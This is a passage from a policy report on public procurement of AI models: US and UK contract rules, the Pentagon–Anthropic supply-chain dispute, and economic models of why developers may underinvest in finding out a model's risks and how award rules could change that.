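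Vought also suggests practices that agencies can score bids on, such as open-source licences, transparent prices and good records of how a company tests its software. The aim is to avoid dependence on a single supplier. A bidder with better evidence about harm earns no extra points unless the agency adds its own criterion for it.

Agencies do collect some information about risk under a second memorandum, M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI" and is mainly about whether large language models answer truthfully and without political bias. Since December 2025, agencies that buy such a model must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy and for its model, system or data cards. In these cards, a developer describes a model, often including the risks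 it has identified, the steps it has taken against them and test scores. A footnote allows agencies to use the documents more broadly in comparing offers if the solicitation includes a relevant scoring factor, so an agency can already reward good evidence about risk.

Without such a factor, the request gives a bidder little reason to find out anything new. Developers usually write a card when they release a model, for no buyer in particular. The card might report in detail on whether the model helps people make biological weapons but contain nothing about missed medical emergencies. The bidder can attach the existing file with almost no work.

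Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software product, so the seller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. Barrett and colleagues found the same obstacle for their fictional robot maker. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask for more, including test results, but says these requests should focus on truthfulness and neutrality.

Federal policy discourages eligibility rules, though they look simpler. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026) quotes a memo by Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who had grown suspicious of entry requirements such as certifications and business history. He thought they shut out new companies, sometimes on purpose, and warned contracting staff to expect a call asking how a requirement affects a project's chance of success. His worry is reasonable, since a small company may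 have a safe system and no certificate. Agencies would probably do better to score the evidence than to require a credential.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, also faces a legal limit on what it can require from bidders. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out a rule that the agency's regulation must not require a certification from a bidder unless a particular federal statute allows it. Without such a statute, GSA could not require bidders to certify that a risk estimate is complete and honest, even though federal law already makes some contractors certify their cost data.

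On 28 September 2026, after drafts in March and June, the US General Services Administration (GSA) issued the final text of a standard clause for contracts that involve large language models. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it applies to new solicitations from 19 October. The clause covers purchases in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data directly.

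Once a contract is running, the clause lets officials assess the model for safety and other factors and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the contractor must provide reasonable means for human oversight and report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms.

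None of this requires a risk estimate before the award. Suppliers must report weakened guardrails, but the clause does not ask bidders for a starting measurement, and a supplier without one may not notice when an update makes the guardrails worse. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that contractors must provide documentation and testing methods on request, but that duty relates to the principles on truthfulness and bias.

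### American defence

Military policy puts more weight on getting models quickly and keeping control of them than on evidence from bidders. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for the most advanced models to reach defence and intelligence staff "without delay". It gives the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they can bring in models quickly from several suppliers.

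NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. Robustness could become an acceptance criterion if the conditions and the minimum performance were specified, but the memorandum specifies neither. It leaves the testing methods to officials, who had 120 days to submit them for review, and it requires publication only "where appropriate". The government could therefore buy a company's model more quickly without the company ever seeing the tests the model had to pass.

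The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and the documentation of how a model was developed. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department may use in future. These guidelines are the most promising way to get risk estimates before contracts are awarded in American defence, since they could require bidders to supply them.

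The act's compulsory assessments come too late to affect a first purchase. They are due by January 2028 and cover "major" AI systems, which by definition already have at least 500 users a year in the department. The Secretary of Defense must assess these systems, though suppliers may have to cooperate.

Two other sections deal with different risks. Section 1513 calls for security requirements on AI contractors in proportion to the risk that somebody steals or tampers with their technology (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). A secure model could still give a soldier the wrong coordinates. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Because this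 rule is based on origin, evidence that a particular model was harmless would not by itself make it eligible.

In October 2026 the Pentagon also told its buyers how to apply M-26-04. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) relays a report that the guidance includes standard solicitation language listing the documents suppliers must provide. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* says that buyers may also seek information on evaluations and safeguards, depending on the system's intended use and risk. That flexibility could be useful, but the guidance is meant to establish whether a model is truthful and neutral. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but these would cover models already in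 use.

### British defence and American cities

The standard British definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-056, which sets out the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors. The requirements bind a company through its contract, and the contractor must then identify hazards, assess their risks and produce a safety case. Before then, a bidder has to provide only what the invitation to tender asks for. That may include a draft safety management plan, which describes how the company would look for hazards and who would be responsible. The plan contains no estimate of risk, but it helps the ministry judge whether the bidder is competent to make one.

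JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI, is a directive to the ministry itself. It too applies to suppliers through the requirements that officials write into tenders and contracts.

Companies often design military equipment under the contract itself, so there is no finished system to examine when they bid. This is a sensible reason to leave the full safety case until after award, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose AI model that is already on sale. The model's developer could at least submit its existing test results and state what the tests did not cover.

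Some American local governments ask AI suppliers to complete the AI FactSheet, a form published by the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that began in San José, California. The supplier describes the system's training and test data, its performance, any known bias, and the conditions in which it works badly. A city that requires the form with every bid, rather than only from the winner, can compare the answers before choosing. Even a fully completed form is not a risk estimate, because a supplier can report 95% accuracy without working out who would be harmed by the other 5%, or how badly.

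None of the rules in the table below requires bidders to submit a risk estimate.

| Rules | Before award | After award |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (US civilian agencies) | Agency lists risks and tests offers as far as practicable | Regular evaluation with data hidden from the supplier; official authorisation before the system goes into use |
| M-26-04 (US civilian agencies; the Pentagon also applies it) | Agency requests the use policy and existing model, system or data cards | Supplier must correct breaches of the truthfulness and neutrality principles |
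| GSA clause (GSA contracts) | Bidder accepts the terms | Notice of weakened guardrails within seven days; government may assess or suspend the model |
| NSPM-11 (US national security) | Agencies secure terms that prevent supplier interference | Termination for repeated conduct against the policy |
| 2026 defence authorisation act (Pentagon) | Ban on certain foreign AI; guidelines for evaluating future models still to come | Department assesses major systems by January 2028; security duties for contractors |
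| Defence Standard 00-056 (UK defence) | Whatever the invitation to tender requests | Hazard analysis and safety case evidence |
| AI FactSheet (US local governments) | Completed form, if the city asks for it with the bid | Completed form, if the city asks only the winner |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can lose its standing with a government for reasons unrelated to the quality of its risk estimates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. The dispute was therefore about eligibility, the first of the five stages.

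The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This concern is serious because a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that the supplier cannot switch it off or change how it behaves. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its speech.

Courts have so far disagreed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to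 rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The contract rules of 2026 also concern the use and control of AI. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's first draft clause followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. That draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA retreated from this position in June.

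NSPM-11, issued the same month, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, although the White House allows waivers of up to a year.

A company could meet these terms without investigating its model, or fail them despite having excellent safety evidence. The terms may even discourage some investigations. Suppose a developer is considering testing how often its model mistakes civilians for fighters in drone images, and the true rate is one image in 200. If the buyer accepts limits on use, the company can exclude targeting and still sell the model for logistics and translation. If the buyer refuses all limits, a company that has found this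 error rate must either supply the model for a use it knows to be dangerous or lose the whole contract, so it might prefer not to run the test. This is a prediction from the incentives, and there is no public evidence that a supplier has behaved this way.

The government could keep its authority over lawful uses and still require each bidder to estimate the risk of every intended use. It could also promise not to treat a bad result for one use as a refusal to supply the model for the others. A developer that found a one-in-200 error rate in targeting would then report it, and the Pentagon would decide whether to use the model for that purpose.

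## Why developers may spend too little on finding out the risk

A developer has a financial reason to investigate its model if the findings could save it more than the investigation costs. But much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other people, so an investigation that benefits society more than it costs can still lose the developer money.

### A worked example

Take a developer that has finished a model and must decide whether to investigate it before release. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

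- *V* = 100 is what the developer earns by releasing the model.
- *p* = 0.2 is the probability that the model is dangerous.
- *H* = 1,000 is the harm that a dangerous model does if released.
- *s* is the share of that harm that the developer bears, through lawsuits, fines or lost business.
- *c* = 5 is the cost of a full investigation, which shows for certain whether the model is dangerous.

For simplicity, we assume that the developer's earnings are the release's only benefit to society and that nobody can repair a dangerous model.

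Suppose the developer is free to release the model whenever it likes. If it releases without investigating, it earns 100 and expects to bear harm of 0.2 × 1,000 × *s*, so it makes 100 − 200*s* on average. If it investigates and releases only a safe model, it earns 100 four times in five and pays 5 for the investigation, which comes to 75. Investigating is the better choice when

*p*(*sH* − *V*) > *c*.

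The left side is the chance of finding a danger, multiplied by what the developer saves by holding back a dangerous model. With these figures, *s* must exceed 12.5% for the developer to pay for the investigation. If *s* is below 10%, the developer would not want even a free investigation, because it would profit from releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

Society as a whole bears all of the harm. It gains 75 if the developer investigates and loses 100 if the developer releases the model without investigating. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm will still not investigate.

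The assumption about repairs matters a great deal. If the developer could remove the danger for 20, a bad finding would cost it 20 instead of 100, and it would investigate once its share exceeded 4.5%. Companies are therefore likely to be much more willing to look for faults they can fix than for faults that would end the product.

The developer also acts on its own guess about *p*, which may be too low. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume, rather than show, that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will cause. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 1 in 200, for example, would not pay for the investigation even if it had to bear all the harm, because it would expect to save only 4.5 by spending 5. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a tax on harm cannot produce the right amount of testing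 when the regulator does not know what developers believe.

### How much of the harm developers bear

The share *s* is probably low for harm to strangers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product liability law. Contracts divide losses between the provider and the business that uses the model, but they do nothing for the person harmed. An employee who approves an AI system's last step may be blamed for an error that began in a component somebody else designed. The book applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents, which is that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it.

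A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a start-up with assets of 50 causes harm of 1,000, it can pay for at most 5% of the harm, whatever a court orders. The share a company bears therefore tends to fall as the harm grows, which weakens its incentive to investigate the risks that could harm society most. This limit matters much less for the richest developers, except in a catastrophe.

### When the developer must submit a report

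Now suppose an award authority requires a test report before release and refuses any model that fails. The developer can still choose the test. Instead of the full investigation, it can buy a weak test for 1, which passes every safe model and half of the dangerous ones. The weak test passes nine models in ten, so a developer that bears none of the harm makes 90 − 1 = 89 on average, compared with 75 from the full investigation.

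The weak test leads to a false approval one time in ten, and each false approval does 1,000 of harm to society. The average result for society is 89 − 100, a loss of 11.

| Developer's choice | Developer's gain if it bears no harm | Developer's gain if it bears 20% | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 100 | 60 | −100 |
| Weak test, release if passed | 89 | 69 | −11 |
| Full investigation, release if safe | 75 | 75 | 75 |
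| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reporting rule cuts society's loss here from 100 to 11, but society would still be better off if nobody released the model. The report the authority receives contains much less information than the developer could have obtained by spending another 4.

An authority that understood the weak test would not accept it. A model that passes still has a 1 in 9 chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is 111, more than the 100 its release is worth. A developer gains from using the weak test only if officials mistake it for a good one, or if the law requires them to accept any honest report, as California's law in effect does. In an early version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) also found that mandatory testing alone was not enough to produce the best outcome for society.

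The developer would choose the full investigation voluntarily if it bore more than 14% of the harm. This threshold is slightly higher than the 12.5% needed when the only alternative was no test. A cheap test already catches some of the worst cases, so a full investigation prevents less additional harm. A large enough penalty for false approvals would have the same effect as a larger share of the harm.

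### Why firms learn more when they may keep quiet

In the example so far, the developer reports whatever it finds. Polinsky and Shavell found that more firms investigate if they are allowed to withhold bad results. The option to hide a bad result is one reason. Another is that a firm that never investigated earns less than it would under compulsory disclosure, because buyers suspect that it is hiding something.

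One of their numerical examples shows how this can benefit society. A product is worth 7 to one buyer in ten and 5 to the rest. It costs nothing to make and causes its user harm of either 4 or 6, with a 75% chance of 6. Half of the firms can find out the level of harm for 0.2, and the other half for 1.

If firms must disclose what they learn, knowing the harm is worth 0.175 to a firm. Investigating costs even the low-cost firms 0.2, so no firm investigates. Buyers then assume the average harm of 5.5, only the keenest tenth of them buy, and the gain to society is 0.15. If firms may withhold what they learn, the information is worth 0.218 to them, so the low-cost firms investigate. Firms that find a harm of 4 announce it and sell to everyone, while those that find a harm of 6 say nothing. The gain to society rises to 0.163.

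The result reverses if the chance of the higher harm is only 20%. Knowing the harm is then worth 0.22 to a firm even when it must disclose what it finds, so firms with low costs investigate under either rule. Letting them stay silent adds no knowledge and hides bad results, so the gain to society falls from 0.79 to 0.70. Allowing silence is worthwhile only if it leads more firms to investigate and the value of the extra knowledge exceeds the loss from what firms conceal.

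Letting firms stay silent about bad results is therefore a poor policy for an authority that approves AI models. In the example where silence helps, the whole benefit comes from good results, which persuade cautious buyers that the product is safer than they feared. Nobody avoids any harm, because the firms that find the higher harm never disclose it. An authority deciding whether to release a model that could hurt people other than its buyers mostly needs to know about the bad results.

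Under compulsory disclosure, a firm still collects only part of the value of what it learns. Polinsky and Shavell show that when demand for the product is linear, the firm's gain from investigating is exactly half of society's gain. Buyers get the other half by making better purchases. A firm could therefore investigate too little even if it disclosed everything and its product harmed only its customers.

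Economic theory sometimes predicts too much investigation. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose it. A seller can profit from knowing more than the buyer even when the knowledge creates no value for anyone else. An AI developer could therefore spend heavily on tests that are likely to make its model look good.

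### What liability changes

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Buyers know they will be compensated, so the risk no longer affects what they will pay, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still wants to know the risk, because it pays for the harm and its price should reflect that.

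Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In that analysis, firms take the required care and pay nothing, so liability does not reduce their reasons for hiding bad news.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) had studied accidents in general. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as is best for society, and to take the right amount of care. In the worked example, strict liability sets *s* at 100%, so the developer's calculation is the same as society's. In the 2012 analysis, however, a firm with market power may still learn too little, and in some cases too much, because it does not collect everything that buyers gain from a well-informed price.

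For negligence, Shavell found that the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider only the care a person took or also whether they informed themselves about the risk. An AI developer's ignorance is a good defence if the court asks only whether it took sensible precautions against the dangers it knew about, but is evidence of fault if the court asks whether a careful developer would have tested for the danger.

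Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to find out its risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a cautious company that does not know whether an accident would cause small or large damage. Finding out would help it choose its precautions, but it might also learn that it faces much higher costs. If it stays ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. They found that the benefit of insurance at this price can outweigh the benefit of better precautions, so a company with insurance may turn down an investigation even when it is free. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have moved to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Losing this cover is usually bad for companies, but it could strengthen their incentive to learn about the risk, provided they are rich enough to pay for the harm themselves.

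### Waiting for a rival to pay

Polinsky and Shavell assume, as a deliberate simplification, that every firm sells a different product, so a firm learns nothing about other firms' products by studying its own. Frontier models are more alike than this assumption allows. If a study shows that a common training method leaves a hidden fault, every developer that uses the method learns something about its own model.

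Suppose five developers each bear 20% of the harm their models do. In the worked example, learning the truth before release is worth 0.2 × (200 − 100) = 20 to each developer. A study that costs 50 and reveals the truth about all five models is worth 100 to the group, but no developer would pay for it alone.

Developers may not run even a cheap study, because each does better if a rival pays for it. If the study costs 5, a developer gains 15 by paying for it and 20 if a rival pays and publishes. Each has a reason to wait, and they may all reach their release dates without anyone having run the study. Publishing a finding that the method they all use is safe also helps competitors, because it clears their models along with the developer's own. Where courts judge a company's care by the customs of its industry, a developer can also defend itself by showing that no other developer ran the study.

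Free-riding is probably a smaller problem for routine tests before an award than for research into which tests are worth running. A company can learn little about its own filters from a test of whether another company's filters block requests for help with a cyberattack.

### Reasons not to know

A developer can gain from not knowing about a risk if a rule imposes a costly duty once the risk is found. Suppose a developer must add safeguards costing 30 if a test shows that its model has a dangerous capability, and these safeguards would prevent the harm. The test is accurate and costs 1. If the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, the developer's 2% share of the harm is 20.

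If the developer runs the test, it pays 1 and has a one in five chance of having to spend another 30, so testing costs it 7 on average. If it doesn't run the test, it expects to bear harm of 4. It will therefore leave the model untested, although testing would save society 200 in expected harm for a cost of 7. The threshold is meant to make dangerous models safer, but it gives the developer a reason to avoid finding out whether its model is dangerous. A rule that required the safeguards unless a test showed they were unnecessary would instead give the developer a reason to test.

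Making the test compulsory helps only partly, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. They can give the model good tools and a week to break into a network, or just a plain prompt and an afternoon. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can choose the weaker test and report the result truthfully.

Fear of legal liability may also discourage developers from finding out the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. After an incident, they then bury what investigators found to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason why AI should be immune. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, similarly warns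 that developers, evaluators and governments may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about a danger if they lack legal protection for disclosing it before a remedy exists.

A company that expects to suppress a finding can save money by not looking for it. The evidence from cyber insurance is only suggestive for AI, because it concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, when litigation is close and lawyers are already involved. The allegations about Meta's virtual reality research are more relevant, because they concern research on products that were still on sale, but they do not concern frontier models, and Meta disputes them.

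### Customers who pay for safety

A developer that bears no legal liability may still invest in safety if its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this for a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money, but the model's provider loses nothing directly.

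Events in the model run in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes business from its rivals. If five agencies sell services halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's accident costs raises its own profit by 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's total profit, because its rivals' profits fall. Competition can also reduce spending on safety, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

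The provider is more likely to spend too little. Its work makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it has to bargain over its payment, so it gets only part of the gain. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider has half of the bargaining power, and doubling the effect on an agency's safety takes four times as much of the provider's data. As long as the agencies still add safety training of their own, the provider then invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates its fee separately.

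Tsoy also considered making the provider liable. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety spending does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages spending on safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages that spending. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

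This is good evidence that, at least in theory, a market can reward safety without legal liability. It is weaker evidence about risk estimates before an award, because Tsoy models spending that makes a system safer, not spending that reveals how dangerous it is, and he excludes catastrophic harm. The agencies in his model also know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models, so real customers often lack this information. Customers who cannot tell whether a model has been investigated well have no reason to pay more for one that has.

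### Reputation, investors and conscience

The prospect of losing business can replace legal liability as a reason to investigate risk. In the worked example, the developer investigates if a disaster would cost it more than 125 in legal damages and lost business combined. If the unit is millions of dollars, that is a small amount for a large AI company, and a disaster that everyone traced to its model could easily cost more. Such a company therefore has a strong reason to investigate dangers that would be sudden, large and clearly its own fault.

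The incentive is much weaker when blame is uncertain. If people would trace only one disaster in four to the developer, the loss of business from a traced disaster would have to exceed 500 to have the same effect. A fraud that uses several companies' models, or a slow decline in the quality of public debate, may not damage any one company's reputation. A company may also fear its own findings more than the harm, because a published result that its model is dangerous damages the company's reputation at once, whereas the harm may never happen.

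Investors have a reason to ask about risks that could destroy the value of their shares. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists investors' due diligence among the market forces that could govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and procurement standards, and uses BP's oil spill as a case study. But investors lose money through the company's losses, so, like the company, they have no financial reason to ask about harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing.

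Some developers may investigate because they care about the harm itself. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model designed to produce information about possible risks before wider use. This shows that a developer can choose to learn more before a full release even when no statute requires it, but one case cannot show how common such behaviour is, and the limited release may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests.

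In the worked example, a developer needs only limited concern for others to make the right decision. Even if it bore none of the harm, it would prefer the full investigation to an untested release if it valued each dollar of other people's losses at more than 12.5 cents of its own profit. Competition raises this threshold. If the investigation delayed the release and let a rival take sales worth 40, the threshold would be 28.5 cents.

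## Award rules that make developers investigate more

The most direct way to make a developer investigate is to refuse the award until it has done so. In the worked example, a developer that bore none of the harm made 100 by releasing its model untested and 75 by investigating first. If the authority refuses every model that has not been fully investigated, the developer makes 75 by investigating and nothing otherwise, so it will investigate. It would do so even if the investigation cost nearly 80 instead of 5.

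### Refusal unless the developer shows safety

American and European chemicals laws have divided this burden very differently. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before it began making a new chemical. It had to hand over any safety tests it already had, but it did not have to run new ones. If the agency raised no objection in time, production could start. To order tests, the agency had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people would be widely exposed to it, which was hard when nobody had tested it. A company that ran no tests therefore had no results to disclose and a good chance of going ahead. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now reach a finding on each new chemical's safety before production begins.

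The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with a file of data, and the required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Staying ignorant doesn't help a company, because it cannot sell the substance without the data. Once it has filed the data, though, it can usually sell without waiting for a regulator to find the substance safe.

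An AI authority could combine the European duty to produce data with the American finding of safety. It would need to publish the minimum evidence it will accept. For the system that passes urgent patient messages to a nurse, the minimum might be a test on 15,000 emergency messages with none missed. Such a result would give about 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one in 5,000 emergency messages.

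Developers will tend to do only the minimum required. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple case in which the regulator approves every model above a threshold and safer models cost more to build. Each developer then spends exactly enough to reach the threshold, or does not apply. If the authority has left a hazard off its list, the rule gives developers no extra reason to study it.

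A required minimum investment in safety can reduce safety if it binds only some of the companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, with a separate minimum for each. According to Bornstein and colleagues, the paper found that regulation can backfire when it applies to only one of the two, and can improve safety when it applies to both. An authority that licenses medical chatbots should therefore also ask the developer of the underlying model for evidence.

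Some bad systems will pass a test by luck, so a developer may apply without knowing whether its system is good enough. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how an entry fee could deter such applications. The developer pays the fee, the authority tests the system from outside, and the value of the licence depends on the results. Suppose the fee is 10 and a licence is worth 15 if the system passes. The developer of a sound system that passes nine times in ten earns 13.5 on average before the fee, so it applies, while the developer of an unsound system that passes half the time earns only 7.5 and stays away.

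Their basic model assumes that developers know how good their systems are. With the same figures, a developer that doesn't know has a reason to find out. If it thinks its system is equally likely to be sound or unsound, applying without checking earns 0.5 on average after the fee. Checking first, and applying only if the system is sound, earns 1.75 on average before the cost of the check, so the developer would pay up to 1.25 to check.

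This kind of scheme can fail when the authority applies several criteria separately. For example, a system might have to answer more than 88% of medical questions and more than 88% of legal questions safely. Model A scores 100% and 80%, model B scores 80% and 100%, and both fail. A provider that sends each question to A or B at random scores 90% on both subjects and passes. So does an honest developer whose single model scores 90% on both, and the authority cannot tell the two apart. A licence is worth as much to the honest developer as the average of what it would be worth to a developer with model A and one with model B. Any fee high enough to keep out both of them will therefore keep out the honest developer too.

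Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, a scheme can exclude every bad provider and keep every good one only if all random mixtures of bad systems are also bad. Safety rules with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control will often fail this test. The authority must then either let in some bad systems or exclude some good ones. Where the harm could be catastrophic, it should probably exclude some good ones.

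### Paying for the estimate

A demanding minimum standard for risk estimates makes applying more expensive. This matters most for contracts, where only the winner recovers the cost. Suppose a contract brings 20 in profit before the cost of bidding, and the required risk estimate costs 5. Four equally strong bidders each have a one-in-four chance of winning, so each expects to earn 5 and spend 5, and they break even. If a fifth joins, each expects to earn 4 and loses 1 on average. The buyer can attract more bidders by paying each losing bidder 3.

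| Equal bidders | Average profit with no payment | Average profit if losers get 3 | Total paid to losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.40 | 12 |
| 8 | −2.50 | 0.13 | 21 |
| 9 | −2.78 | −0.11 | 24 |

In general, if the winner's profit is *V*, each estimate costs *c* and each loser receives *r*, bidding is worthwhile for up to (*V* − *r*)/(*c* − *r*) companies. In this example that is 17/2, so it is worthwhile for up to eight.

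The buyer pays 21 for this, which is more than the winner's profit. The buyer might do better to invite only four bidders and require a more thorough estimate. If each loser gets 3, four bidders can each afford to spend 7.25 on the estimate, and the buyer pays only 9.

American agencies have long made such payments, called stipends or honoraria, on design-build projects, where one company both designs and builds a road or bridge. LegalFix's *Section 636.113* reproduces a federal rule under which stipends usually cover a third to a half of the estimated cost of a proposal. Washington State law requires agencies to pay losing finalists an amount "sufficient to generate meaningful competition" (quoted in Washington State Department of Enterprise Services, 2022).

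Stipends have often been too small. *Use of Stipends on Design-Build Projects* (2011), a blog post, cites industry surveys that put them at between 0.01% and 0.25% of a project's budget, which rarely covers the cost of a proposal. Washington State's transport department recommended at least 0.30% of the estimated project cost, meaning to cover 30% to 50% of what bidders spent, but bidders said it covered 20% or less. The department's *Minimum Stipend Amounts for Design-Build Projects* (2024) therefore raised the minimum, which went from $225,000 to $656,250 for a $75 million project to help fish get past a road.

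It is uncertain whether extra bidders save the buyer enough money to pay for the stipends. Currier found that one more bidder lowered prices in American public procurement auctions by 10%. Alleman, Stanford and colleagues studied 159 American highway projects (*An Examination of Competition on Traditional and Design-Build Highway Construction Projects*, 2017). When the cheapest bid won, projects with more bidders tended to have lower prices relative to the agency's own estimate. They found no such relationship on design-build projects where the agency also scored quality. Those projects are more like a purchase in which safety counts, so a government buying AI should not expect lower prices to cover its stipends, which would mainly pay for better information about risk.

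Stipends alone don't make bidders work harder. In the example, winning is worth 20 and losing is now worth 3, so a bidder gains only 17 by winning rather than losing. A company that submits a worthless estimate costing 1 makes a profit of 2 even if it is certain to lose. The buyer should therefore pay stipends only for bids that meet its published minimum standard of evidence.

A buyer that pays losing bidders a stipend can also ask for their findings in return. *Frequently Asked Questions*, American transit guidance revised in 2009, tells agencies to take ownership of the designs and data in the technical proposal if they pay a stipend. An agency buying AI could take the losing bidders' test results and check the winner's system for the hazards those bidders found. Some developers would rather keep their results than take the money, and the federal highway rule lets them choose.

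An authority could also buy test results directly from specialists, provided it could tell good data from bad. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) designed an auction for this in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*. Each seller states a price per result and how informative its data are, and the buyer chooses the cheapest information. If one tester charges 4 for results with a variance of 1 and another charges 2 for results with a variance of 3, the first wins because its price times variance is 4 and the second's is 6. The buyer pays the winner 6 per result, which is what the same amount of information would cost from the second tester.

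Sellers in such an auction are tempted to exaggerate their quality, so the buyer runs a lenient statistical test on the delivered data and cancels the contract if the data fail. Hu and colleagues show that, with this test, making nearly honest claims is close to a seller's best strategy when the buyer takes a large sample. Each seller's quality is fixed in their model, so the auction helps a buyer choose a good tester but does not make a poor one improve.

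### A separate contract for the investigation

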